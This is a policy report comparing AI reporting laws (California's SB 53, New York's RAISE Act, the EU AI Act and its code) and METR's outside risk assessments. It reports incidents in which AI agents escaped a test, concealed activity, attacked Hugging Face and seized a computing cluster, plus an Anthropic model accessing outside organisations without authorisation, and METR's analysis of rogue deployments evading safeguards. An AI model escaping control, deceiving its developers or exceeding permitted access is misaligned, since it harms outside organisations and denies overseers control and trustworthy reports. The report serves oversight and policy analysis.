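Employees may know things that their company's official documents leave out. SB 53 prohibits a frontier developer from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and the provision does not cover reports to the press.

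Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. They must update the employee on the investigation every month and inform officers and directors every quarter, except those the complaint accuses. In court, the employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

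This protection is fairly strong, but it covers only a small group, employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices that AI agents have taken over most of her team's research would often not qualify. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill before it passed. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations of SB 53, but a company doesn't violate SB 53 by automating its research.

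### What a quarterly summary can tell the state

SB 53 does not require the quarterly summaries to fully answer any of an observer's five questions: capability, speed, AI's share, inputs and incidents. Yet the summaries ought to be the best source on these questions, because they are the only part of the law that regularly covers unreleased models.

The summaries are most likely to provide information about capability. A company can't seriously assess whether an internal model could evade its control without testing what the model can do, and the summary may include some of those results. It might also include incidents, if the company considers them relevant to the risk. In both cases the company decides how much detail to give, because the statute requires a summary of "any assessment" without saying what an assessment must contain.

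A company can easily leave out of its reports how fast its AI research is progressing and how much of that progress is due to AI. Suppose its newest internal model has doubled the pace of its research. The company might assess the chance that the model escapes its control, find it low, and send OES a truthful paragraph saying so. It wouldn't have to mention the doubling, because faster research is not itself a catastrophic risk under the statute. It also wouldn't have to report how much computing power or how many staff it used.

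The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports the law's limited scope but warns that the summaries could become a formality, with companies filing one every quarter even when nothing has changed. A short list of standard measurements, such as those Chan and colleagues proposed, would make the summaries more useful and probably easier to write. Three months is also a long time between summaries if progress speeds up sharply, and the law lets a company choose a longer interval if it is "reasonable".

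SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives companies a reason to write carefully. The prohibition exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it doesn't require companies to answer questions that the rest of the law doesn't cover.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This creates a problem for SB 53, because almost all its duties apply to models above that number. The consequences depend on whether the company has ever trained, or begun to train, a larger model.

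| Duty of a large developer | Model above 10^26 | Smaller model from a company that has also trained a larger one | Any model from a company that has never begun a larger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Applies | Applies only if the company's own framework extends to it, and even that is arguable | Does not apply |
| Transparency report | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Internal-use summary | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
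| Incident report | Applies | Encouraged only | Does not apply |
| Protection for covered employees | Applies | Applies | Does not apply |

Employees keep their protection in the middle column because the chapter that protects them covers the dangers of any "foundation model", with no minimum amount of computing, as long as the employer counts as a frontier developer. An employee could therefore have legal protection for warning the attorney general about a model that the company doesn't have to report on.

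Anthropic probably belongs in the middle column for many of its models, because its largest ones may have exceeded the threshold. If so, the company is a frontier developer, but SB 53 doesn't require the system cards it publishes for its smaller models. Outsiders can't check this, partly because they can't tell whether Kaplan counted later training the way the statute does. It is also unclear how to count a small model trained on the output of a large one. The statute adds up the computing for successive versions of the same model, but doesn't mention the computing used for a separate model whose output it was trained on.

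The right-hand column would matter more if Kaplan is correct that a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in one run. A rich company with one of the world's best models would then have no duties under SB 53. Legislators considered covering foundation models below the threshold but removed them from the bill.

Legislators did foresee that the threshold would become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that the law applies to a company. But the department can only advise, because legislators also removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The Reason Foundation warns that an unchanged threshold will miss efficient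 new models while still covering old, inefficient ones.

A threshold based on a company's total computing capacity or research spending would be easier to check, because Epoch AI can roughly estimate both from public evidence. It would also cover internal models and experiments without anyone having to count the operations each one used. But it could also cover a company that rents out its chips and does little frontier research, so it would need an exception for such companies.

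### The July incident

At a legislative hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

The statute's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only if the risk is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face didn't physically hurt anyone, and no one has suggested that it caused damage of that size.

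A company must report one kind of incident even if no harm follows. This is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The statute excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". METR's investigation found that the agents had concealed some of their activity. The test they escaped from measured hacking, not deception, so it isn't obvious that the exclusion applied, though OpenAI could have argued that the risk hadn't materially increased. OES told Mission Local only that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

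According to the state's later lawsuit, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it about the attack days afterwards. OpenAI then disclosed the incident to the public itself. Reports to OES are confidential, so people outside the state government couldn't easily tell whether OpenAI had also filed one, but OES maintained that the company didn't have to.

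Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Earlier drafts of SB 53 might have too, because they included some incidents that hadn't caused harm. The Assembly committee's list of cuts includes one that limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

That change removed the most useful kind of report. When a company reports a loss of control that hurt nobody, the state learns that the company's safeguards are failing while there is still time to fix them. OES reasonably doesn't want a report on every minor security problem, because a small office could miss an important case among hundreds of trivial ones. But a duty to report any loss of control that affects computers outside the company would have covered this incident without requiring reports of routine failures inside a laboratory.

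### Enforcement since January 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell how well companies are complying. Anyone can read the published frameworks and system cards, but the statute doesn't provide for a public count of the confidential summaries. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

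The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then made three releases without publishing any tiers: a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra.

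OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It did assess GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 against an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that document has no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the July incident had just demonstrated. The dispute may depend on which document is legally binding and whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them.

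The case also shows a weakness in a law that enforces companies' own promises. OpenAI is open to this accusation because it made specific commitments, while a company that promises only to "consider" a risk has much less to violate. Even if a court agreed with the Midas Project on all three releases and imposed the maximum fine for each, OpenAI would owe $3 million. The maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large developer.

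Only California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for these penalties. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that he had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In August he opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that he had served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September.

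Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those laws allow fines of only $2,500 per violation, but they also let the state ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models. SB 53 provides only for fines when a company breaks its reporting duties.

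According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted during the investigation that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times in testing. The reporting system had not made this figure public. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give the attorney general's office details of all the incidents it knew about, and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations. The company also said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

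If the allegations are true, even a subpoena gets information slowly from a company that resists. The subpoena still revealed more about OpenAI's failures in a few weeks than SB 53 had made public in ten months. But an investigation like this one starts only after something has visibly gone wrong, so it can't replace routine reports.

### Proposals to strengthen the law

OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed but now wants a stronger version. In August, it asked California to amend the law "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026) describes requests for monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and for stricter cybersecurity throughout development. Both requests address what went wrong in July, but as Goryachev describes them, they would not change which incidents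 a company has to report.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a broader set of proposals. It defends the law's basic approach, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and then verifies their claims. It proposes that California build up its capacity for evaluation, make sure the state receives enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

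California's ability to verify what companies report is currently weak. SB 53 gives the state's Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a company, test a model or demand the data behind a summary, and legislators dropped the audits that could have provided some of these checks. The state has to rely on whistleblowers, outsiders who compare a company's published documents, and the attorney general's ordinary investigative powers.

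### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out much stricter. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that California's law had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry. The New York bill still allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also required companies to report incidents in which a model acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This requirement could well have covered the July attack.

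Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The final version still goes further than SB 53 in some ways. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will oversee developers and publish annual reports.

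New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply to the July incident, and in IFP's reading it wouldn't have covered the incident even if it had been in force. Its reporting deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but that doesn't help if an event isn't reportable. New York's dedicated office may matter more than the shorter deadline, because specialists are more likely to notice when a company's report is evasive. Illinois has adopted a similar framework, according to Ziosi and her co-authors, and each additional state that does so makes a single standard report more valuable to companies.

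### Federal reporting rules and the fight over state laws

The federal government once came close to collecting more information from AI companies than any state does now. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule to carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Every quarter, a company would have had to notify the bureau if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The bureau would then have sent them questions about the training, the security of the finished model and the results of safety tests.

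A federal agency would thus have learned about some models before they existed, and about the computing power companies had available to train them. SB 53 provides neither kind of information. But the bureau never finalised the rule, which lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order. The best argument for putting such a duty in a statute is that a new president can revoke a predecessor's order on the first day in office.

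Congress has not passed a national AI reporting law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy before release. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who report AI security weaknesses or violations of federal law. It would cover far more people than California's SB 53 does, including contractors. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

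Opponents of state regulation have been more active, though they haven't displaced SB 53. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 to 1. The Federal Communications Commission then asked whether it could override state laws with its own regulations. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). In the month they objected, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the administration still needs a judge or Congress to agree.

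A single federal rule would spare companies from filing different reports in different states, and a federal agency could compare the reports with classified information that California doesn't have. Representative Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local he still thinks the federal government is the better regulator. But Congress might override state laws and put very little in their place. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that even copying SB 53 wouldn't be enough. It credits the law with holding companies to their commitments but says transparency alone is insufficient.

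SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. OES may also let companies follow a federal standard for incident reports, or a federal guidance document, if it is at least as strict as California's. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California. If OES accepted one that didn't, companies could send their incident reports only to the federal government, and the state would have to request them from there.

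## Reporting duties in the European Union

The European Union has a single binding law that requires AI companies to report on their most advanced models. The US Congress has not passed an equivalent. The law, called the AI Act, came into force in August 2024 and covers many uses of AI. One chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and coding tools, and the European Commission enforces that chapter through its AI Office. A company in San Francisco has to comply if it offers such a model in the EU.

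Companies inform the AI Office mainly by notifying it that they are going to train a very large model, sending it a report when they release the model, reporting serious incidents, and answering its questions.

### The threshold and the early notice

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

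The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a model also qualifies if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, however little computing it took. The Commission can also designate models itself. A company with one of the world's best models therefore can't escape the EU's rules by training efficiently, though it could escape California's that way. But for now only the amount of computing triggers the duty to notify, so the AI Office might have to find an unusually efficient model on its own.

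A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page, which reproduces the law's text. Companies plan their computing long in advance, so the guidelines call for an estimate before the main training run starts. The notice gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures and explains the method. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. The company doesn't have to mention staff or spending, and it should include actual or forecast test scores only if it is arguing that its model isn't advanced enough to count.

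This early notice resembles the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 and never finalised. The notice gives a government a reliable figure for a single model before the model exists. Outsiders have struggled to estimate this figure.

Unlike SB 53, the guidelines also specify how to count the computing for a small model trained on the output of a large one. The company counts the operations used to generate any private training data, including data it threw away. It doesn't count the operations that trained the larger model, or experiments that only gave its researchers information. Most of the computing used to develop a good small model could therefore be missing from its reported figure.

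### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Act's duties are general. A company must test a model with systemic risk, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

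Signing the code is voluntary, but the law applies whether or not a company signs. If a company signs, the Commission mainly checks whether it is following the code. A company that doesn't sign must show that it complies with the law another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the code's, and can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission may also reduce the fine of a company that has kept its commitments under the code. But following the code isn't "conclusive evidence of compliance". The code is also a temporary arrangement until Europe has formal technical standards.

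The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow AI development in Europe and expose trade secrets.

xAI signed only the safety chapter. In The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said it supported AI safety. It objected to other parts of the Act and the code as harmful to innovation, and called the copyright rules overreach.

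Meta refused to sign the code, as PPC Land reported in July 2025. Its head of global affairs said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot aren't on the list of signatories either. The AI Office may have to ask these companies for information that signatories have promised to send.

### What a Model Report contains

The Safety and Security Model Report is the most informative of these documents. Signatories send one to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk, and the code specifies its contents in some detail.

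| Subject | What the company must tell the AI Office |
|---|---|
| The model | Its design, capabilities and tendencies; how the company trained it; how it differs from the company's other models; the principles and instructions it is meant to follow |
| Its use | How people have used it and are expected to use it, including to develop, oversee or test other models |
| Reasons for going ahead | Why the risks are acceptable, with what safety margin; what would make that argument fail; how the company made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it |
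| Risk assessment | Estimates of each risk, with and without safeguards; all relevant test results and how the company got them; at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test |
| Safeguards | Every safety and security measure, the limits of the safety measures, and which kinds of attacker the security is meant to stop |
| Outside evaluation | Available reports from independent testers and security reviewers; the access and resources the testers had; the reason, if nobody independent tested the model |
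| Expected changes | How the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI; how future models may differ; any new safeguards |
| Wider discoveries | Findings that change the overall risk, such as a much more efficient design or a model whose reasoning people find harder to read |

The random samples are a useful check on the company's conclusions. They might reveal that a model failed a test because of a software bug or because it refused to try, which a table of scores can't show, and the AI Office can ask for more samples. The duty to include all relevant results also makes it harder for a company to report only the reassuring ones.

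The code normally requires outside testing. A signatory can skip it only if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched for qualified testers and couldn't find any. Under SB 53, a large developer only has to say how far outsiders were involved.

The code also gives more weight to automated research than SB 53 does. Signatories must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. The code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a possible source of such risks, and its description of loss of control mentions AI that creates or improves other AI. A signatory whose model has doubled the pace of its research would find it hard to leave this out of an honest risk assessment.

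But the code doesn't require a company to measure how fast its research is going or how much of the work AI does. A company might satisfy the item on use with a few sentences saying that staff use the model to write code and run experiments. The AI Office could learn more from the items on expected changes and wider discoveries, because a company would have to describe plans and findings that it would never publish. Even then, the office would get a description rather than figures it could compare across companies.

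Signatories also have to give the AI Office their safety framework, the general plan behind the individual reports. For each main risk, the company must estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest danger level any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a set of probabilities, with the reasoning behind it. Few other provisions in any law or code require a forecast from companies. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) draws on both the EU code and SB 53, which suggests a company could write one document for both.

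### When the report is due

A signatory must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time it releases the model in Europe. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it immediately sends an interim version with its reasons for releasing the model and any wider discoveries.

The company may redact only what national security law requires, which for an American company might include classified results from the NSA's tests. It can't redact trade secrets, but the AI Office must keep the report confidential, and the public gets at most a summary without sensitive commercial information.

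A company must update the report if something seriously weakens its argument that the model is safe, such as a new capability, a serious incident or a near miss. It must send the new version within five business days of its managers approving it. If the company is deliberately changing a model that is already on sale, it must finish updating the report before the change reaches customers.

A company must also send an update at least every six months on its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a better one in less than a month, or if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. The AI Office will probably learn more from the reports on new models, because companies release new models more often than every six months.

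### Deadlines for incidents

The time a company has to report an incident depends on the harm. It starts when the company learns, or reasonably suspects, that its model was involved.

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
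| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report describes the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. Within 60 days of resolving it, the company must send a final report that analyses the cause and includes any related pattern of near misses.

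These rules cover far more than California's. A serious cyberattack is reportable even if it injures nobody and costs much less than $1 billion, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents appears to be reportable within five days. OpenAI might still be able to argue that it had no duty to report. The code doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as "serious", and the Commission's guidelines describe the legal duty as covering breaches related to "the model or its physical infrastructure", which could exclude an attack on another company's computers. The models were also unreleased, and it isn't settled whether the Act applies to unreleased models.

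高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, publicly complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

### The AI Office's powers and their use so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't punish anyone for ignoring them. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models they released before the duties began. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had four main powers:

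- It can demand documents and information (Article 91).
- It can test a model and require access to it (Article 92).
- It can order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93).
- It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The percentage determines the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

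A later amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act. Companies now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers particular uses of AI. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule, although the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

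The AI Office soon used the first power. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in Europe. Companies whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, but dates them to 1 September. That was probably the day they became public, since *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing that day.

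Ten days later a Commission spokesman told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen discussed requests on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that these requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

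As far as is known, the AI Office has so far only asked companies questions. It still has more power than CAISI, because a company that gives it false or incomplete answers risks a fine. The Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and a public complaints tool, and it could use what people report there to decide what to ask about.

### Does the law reach models that stay inside a company?

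The AI Act was written mainly for products. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, and Article 2(6) exempts models that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* therefore concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market.

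The Commission reads the law more broadly. Under its guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market, even if no customer has access to it, when the company uses it in internal work that is "essential" to a product or service it offers to others, or when its internal use affects the rights of people in the EU.

A model that writes most of the code in a company's products could well count as essential to them. The case is weaker for a model that only helps with AI research. The company would argue that the Act exempts this use as research and development. The Commission could reply that the research has a commercial purpose and not a solely scientific one, because it leads to the next product.

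In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) examines the arguments on both sides and considers the question open. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. Legal experts also disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, so a dispute over those incidents could lead to the first ruling.

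The code is clearer for companies that have signed it. They promise to continue with the development, sale "and/or the use" of a model only if its risks are acceptable, and the code defines use as "use of the model by the Signatory or other actors", which plainly includes internal use. But a Model Report is due only "before placing a model on the market", so a signatory may have to assess the risks of an internal model without having to send the results to the AI Office.

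An internal model can still come under the reporting rules if it is a version of a released one. The Commission treats everything a company develops from the same main training run as a single model. If a company releases a model and then trains it further for its own staff, the improved version falls under the existing duties, and the company should update its Model Report after a large gain in capability. A model from a new training run has no released version to bring it under the rules, and the biggest jumps in capability may well come from such models.

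### One model under two laws

Suppose that an American company with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the EU code. On 4 January 2027 it plans a training run and estimates that training the model will take 8 × 10^25 operations in total. Its staff start using the model on 1 April, and the company releases it in Europe and the United States on 1 July. The estimated number of operations is eight times the EU's threshold but only 80% of California's.

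| Date | What the EU AI Office learns | What California learns |
|---|---|---|
| By 18 January 2027 | The company is training a model with about 8.0 × 10^25 operations | Nothing |
| 1 April to 30 June | Nothing, unless there is a serious incident or the Office asks | Nothing |
| 1 July | The full Model Report, or an interim version | Only what the company chooses to publish |
| By 22 July | The full Model Report, if the company sent an interim one | Nothing more |
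| By 1 January 2028 | An updated report, if the model has changed and is still one of the company's most capable | Nothing |

The AI Office knows the model's size more than five months before its release. It doesn't routinely learn what the model can do until July, when the company has already been using it for three months. If the model greatly sped up the company's research in April, the Office would probably first read about it in the Model Report's description of how staff had used it. The Office could ask earlier, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can test models before release. The company might dispute the Commission's authority over a model it hadn't yet put on the market, though a signatory would have good reasons to cooperate.

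Suppose that in May the model breaks out of a test and attacks another company's servers, without hurting anyone. Under the code, the company should report this to the AI Office within five days of finding out. It wouldn't have to tell California, because the model is below the state's threshold and the harm is too small.

The result in California depends on an estimate of training compute, and with a 30% margin of error, the true figure behind an estimate of 8 × 10^25 operations could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^25 to 10.4 × 10^25. The top of that range is above California's threshold. Slightly more than 2 × 10^25 operations of further training would also put the model over it. Above the threshold, the company would have to publish a transparency report by the release date and include the model in its confidential summaries of internal use. California could therefore receive a risk assessment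 while the model was still internal, before the EU got its Model Report.

If the company decided never to release the model, California would learn nothing about it at 8 × 10^25 operations. The EU might not receive the January notice either, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes that duty as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market".

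## Sending outside evaluators into a company

Neither European nor American law requires an AI company to admit an outside observer while it develops a model, but several companies have done so voluntarily. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments. Each time, METR and the company agree on what METR's staff may see and publish, and the terms have varied a lot.

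### The pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered the month from 16 February. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons before answering. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI and how fast their models were improving.

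METR investigated whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions the agents were capable of), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could get past the safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would survive serious efforts to stop it. It expected that to change substantially within months. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and took over one of the company's computing clusters.

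The pilot assessed companies instead of individual models, and its timing didn't depend on release plans. This approach fills the gap left by government pre-launch tests, which never cover a model that stays internal. METR tentatively plans to repeat the pilot in late 2026.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, some of which required METR to submit reports for approval.

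Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR wouldn't announce the withdrawal. Because the private reports came first, a company could apparently read METR's findings and then withdraw.

Suppose ten companies join such an exercise and four have serious problems controlling their AI. If two of those four leave, the public report would cover eight companies, two of them with serious problems. Readers would put the rate at 25%, when it is 40%. They couldn't correct for this because they wouldn't know that ten companies had started.

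The bias makes an industry look safer than it is, but it doesn't weaken METR's conclusion, which was worrying even though any company with bad results could have left. Under these terms, an outsider also can't tell whether a company missing from the list of participants was never asked, refused, or joined and dropped out.

METR was open about smaller compromises. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it challenged them only for relatively strong reasons. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although a government would want such comparisons when deciding where to look first.

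### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in the year METR assessed one company in much more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment ran from 12 August to 29 October. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly 28 weeks of one person's work.

Besides the interviews and staffing data, the team saw technical evidence, which METR lists in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It includes measurements from pretraining and from reinforcement learning (the later stage, in which a model learns from rewards), the amount of computing used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. California's SB 53 requires companies to report almost none of this.

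METR's list includes the scores of internal models but not access to the models. Lorica writes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to them, so it may have had some limited access. Either way, the main published estimate relies on scores that Anthropic supplied. If Anthropic had tested an older model badly and a newer one well, the error would look like progress, and someone reading a table of scores might not notice. In the four-company pilot, METR ran its own evaluations of the internal models.

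Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR had meant to check how the company divided its computing between making models more capable and making them safer. In September, Anthropic had published its own figures on how it allocates computing, and METR's check could have helped outsiders decide how far to trust them.

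As usual, METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, which it mostly used to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Mowshowitz says the team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, so its expectations, at least, don't seem to have biased it towards that result.

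An ordinary test before a release gives an evaluator much less to work with. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 over the internet, and used five tasks. It was trying to answer nearly the same questions: whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Testing the model is a reasonable way to approach the first question, but test scores are only indirect evidence on the second, which is about events inside the company.

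### How METR reached its numbers

METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that can be marked. METR is uncertain how far the result applies to messier work. AP (2026) left out this limit when it reported that the company was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

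The main estimates have different origins and deserve different amounts of trust.

| What METR estimated | Result | Range | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times | METR wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 | Judgement, using public and redacted evidence |
| Growth of Anthropic's capabilities index since October 2025, compared with before | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% interval) | Scores of Anthropic's models |
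| The same, with other choices in the analysis | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 | Scores of Anthropic's models |
| Growth of the index when it includes all developers' models | 1.4 times | Not given | Scores of many companies' models |
| Share of the current speed-up due to AI | About 80% | "Substantially uncertain" | Judgement |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose before. If the score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, and the company now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in almost two.

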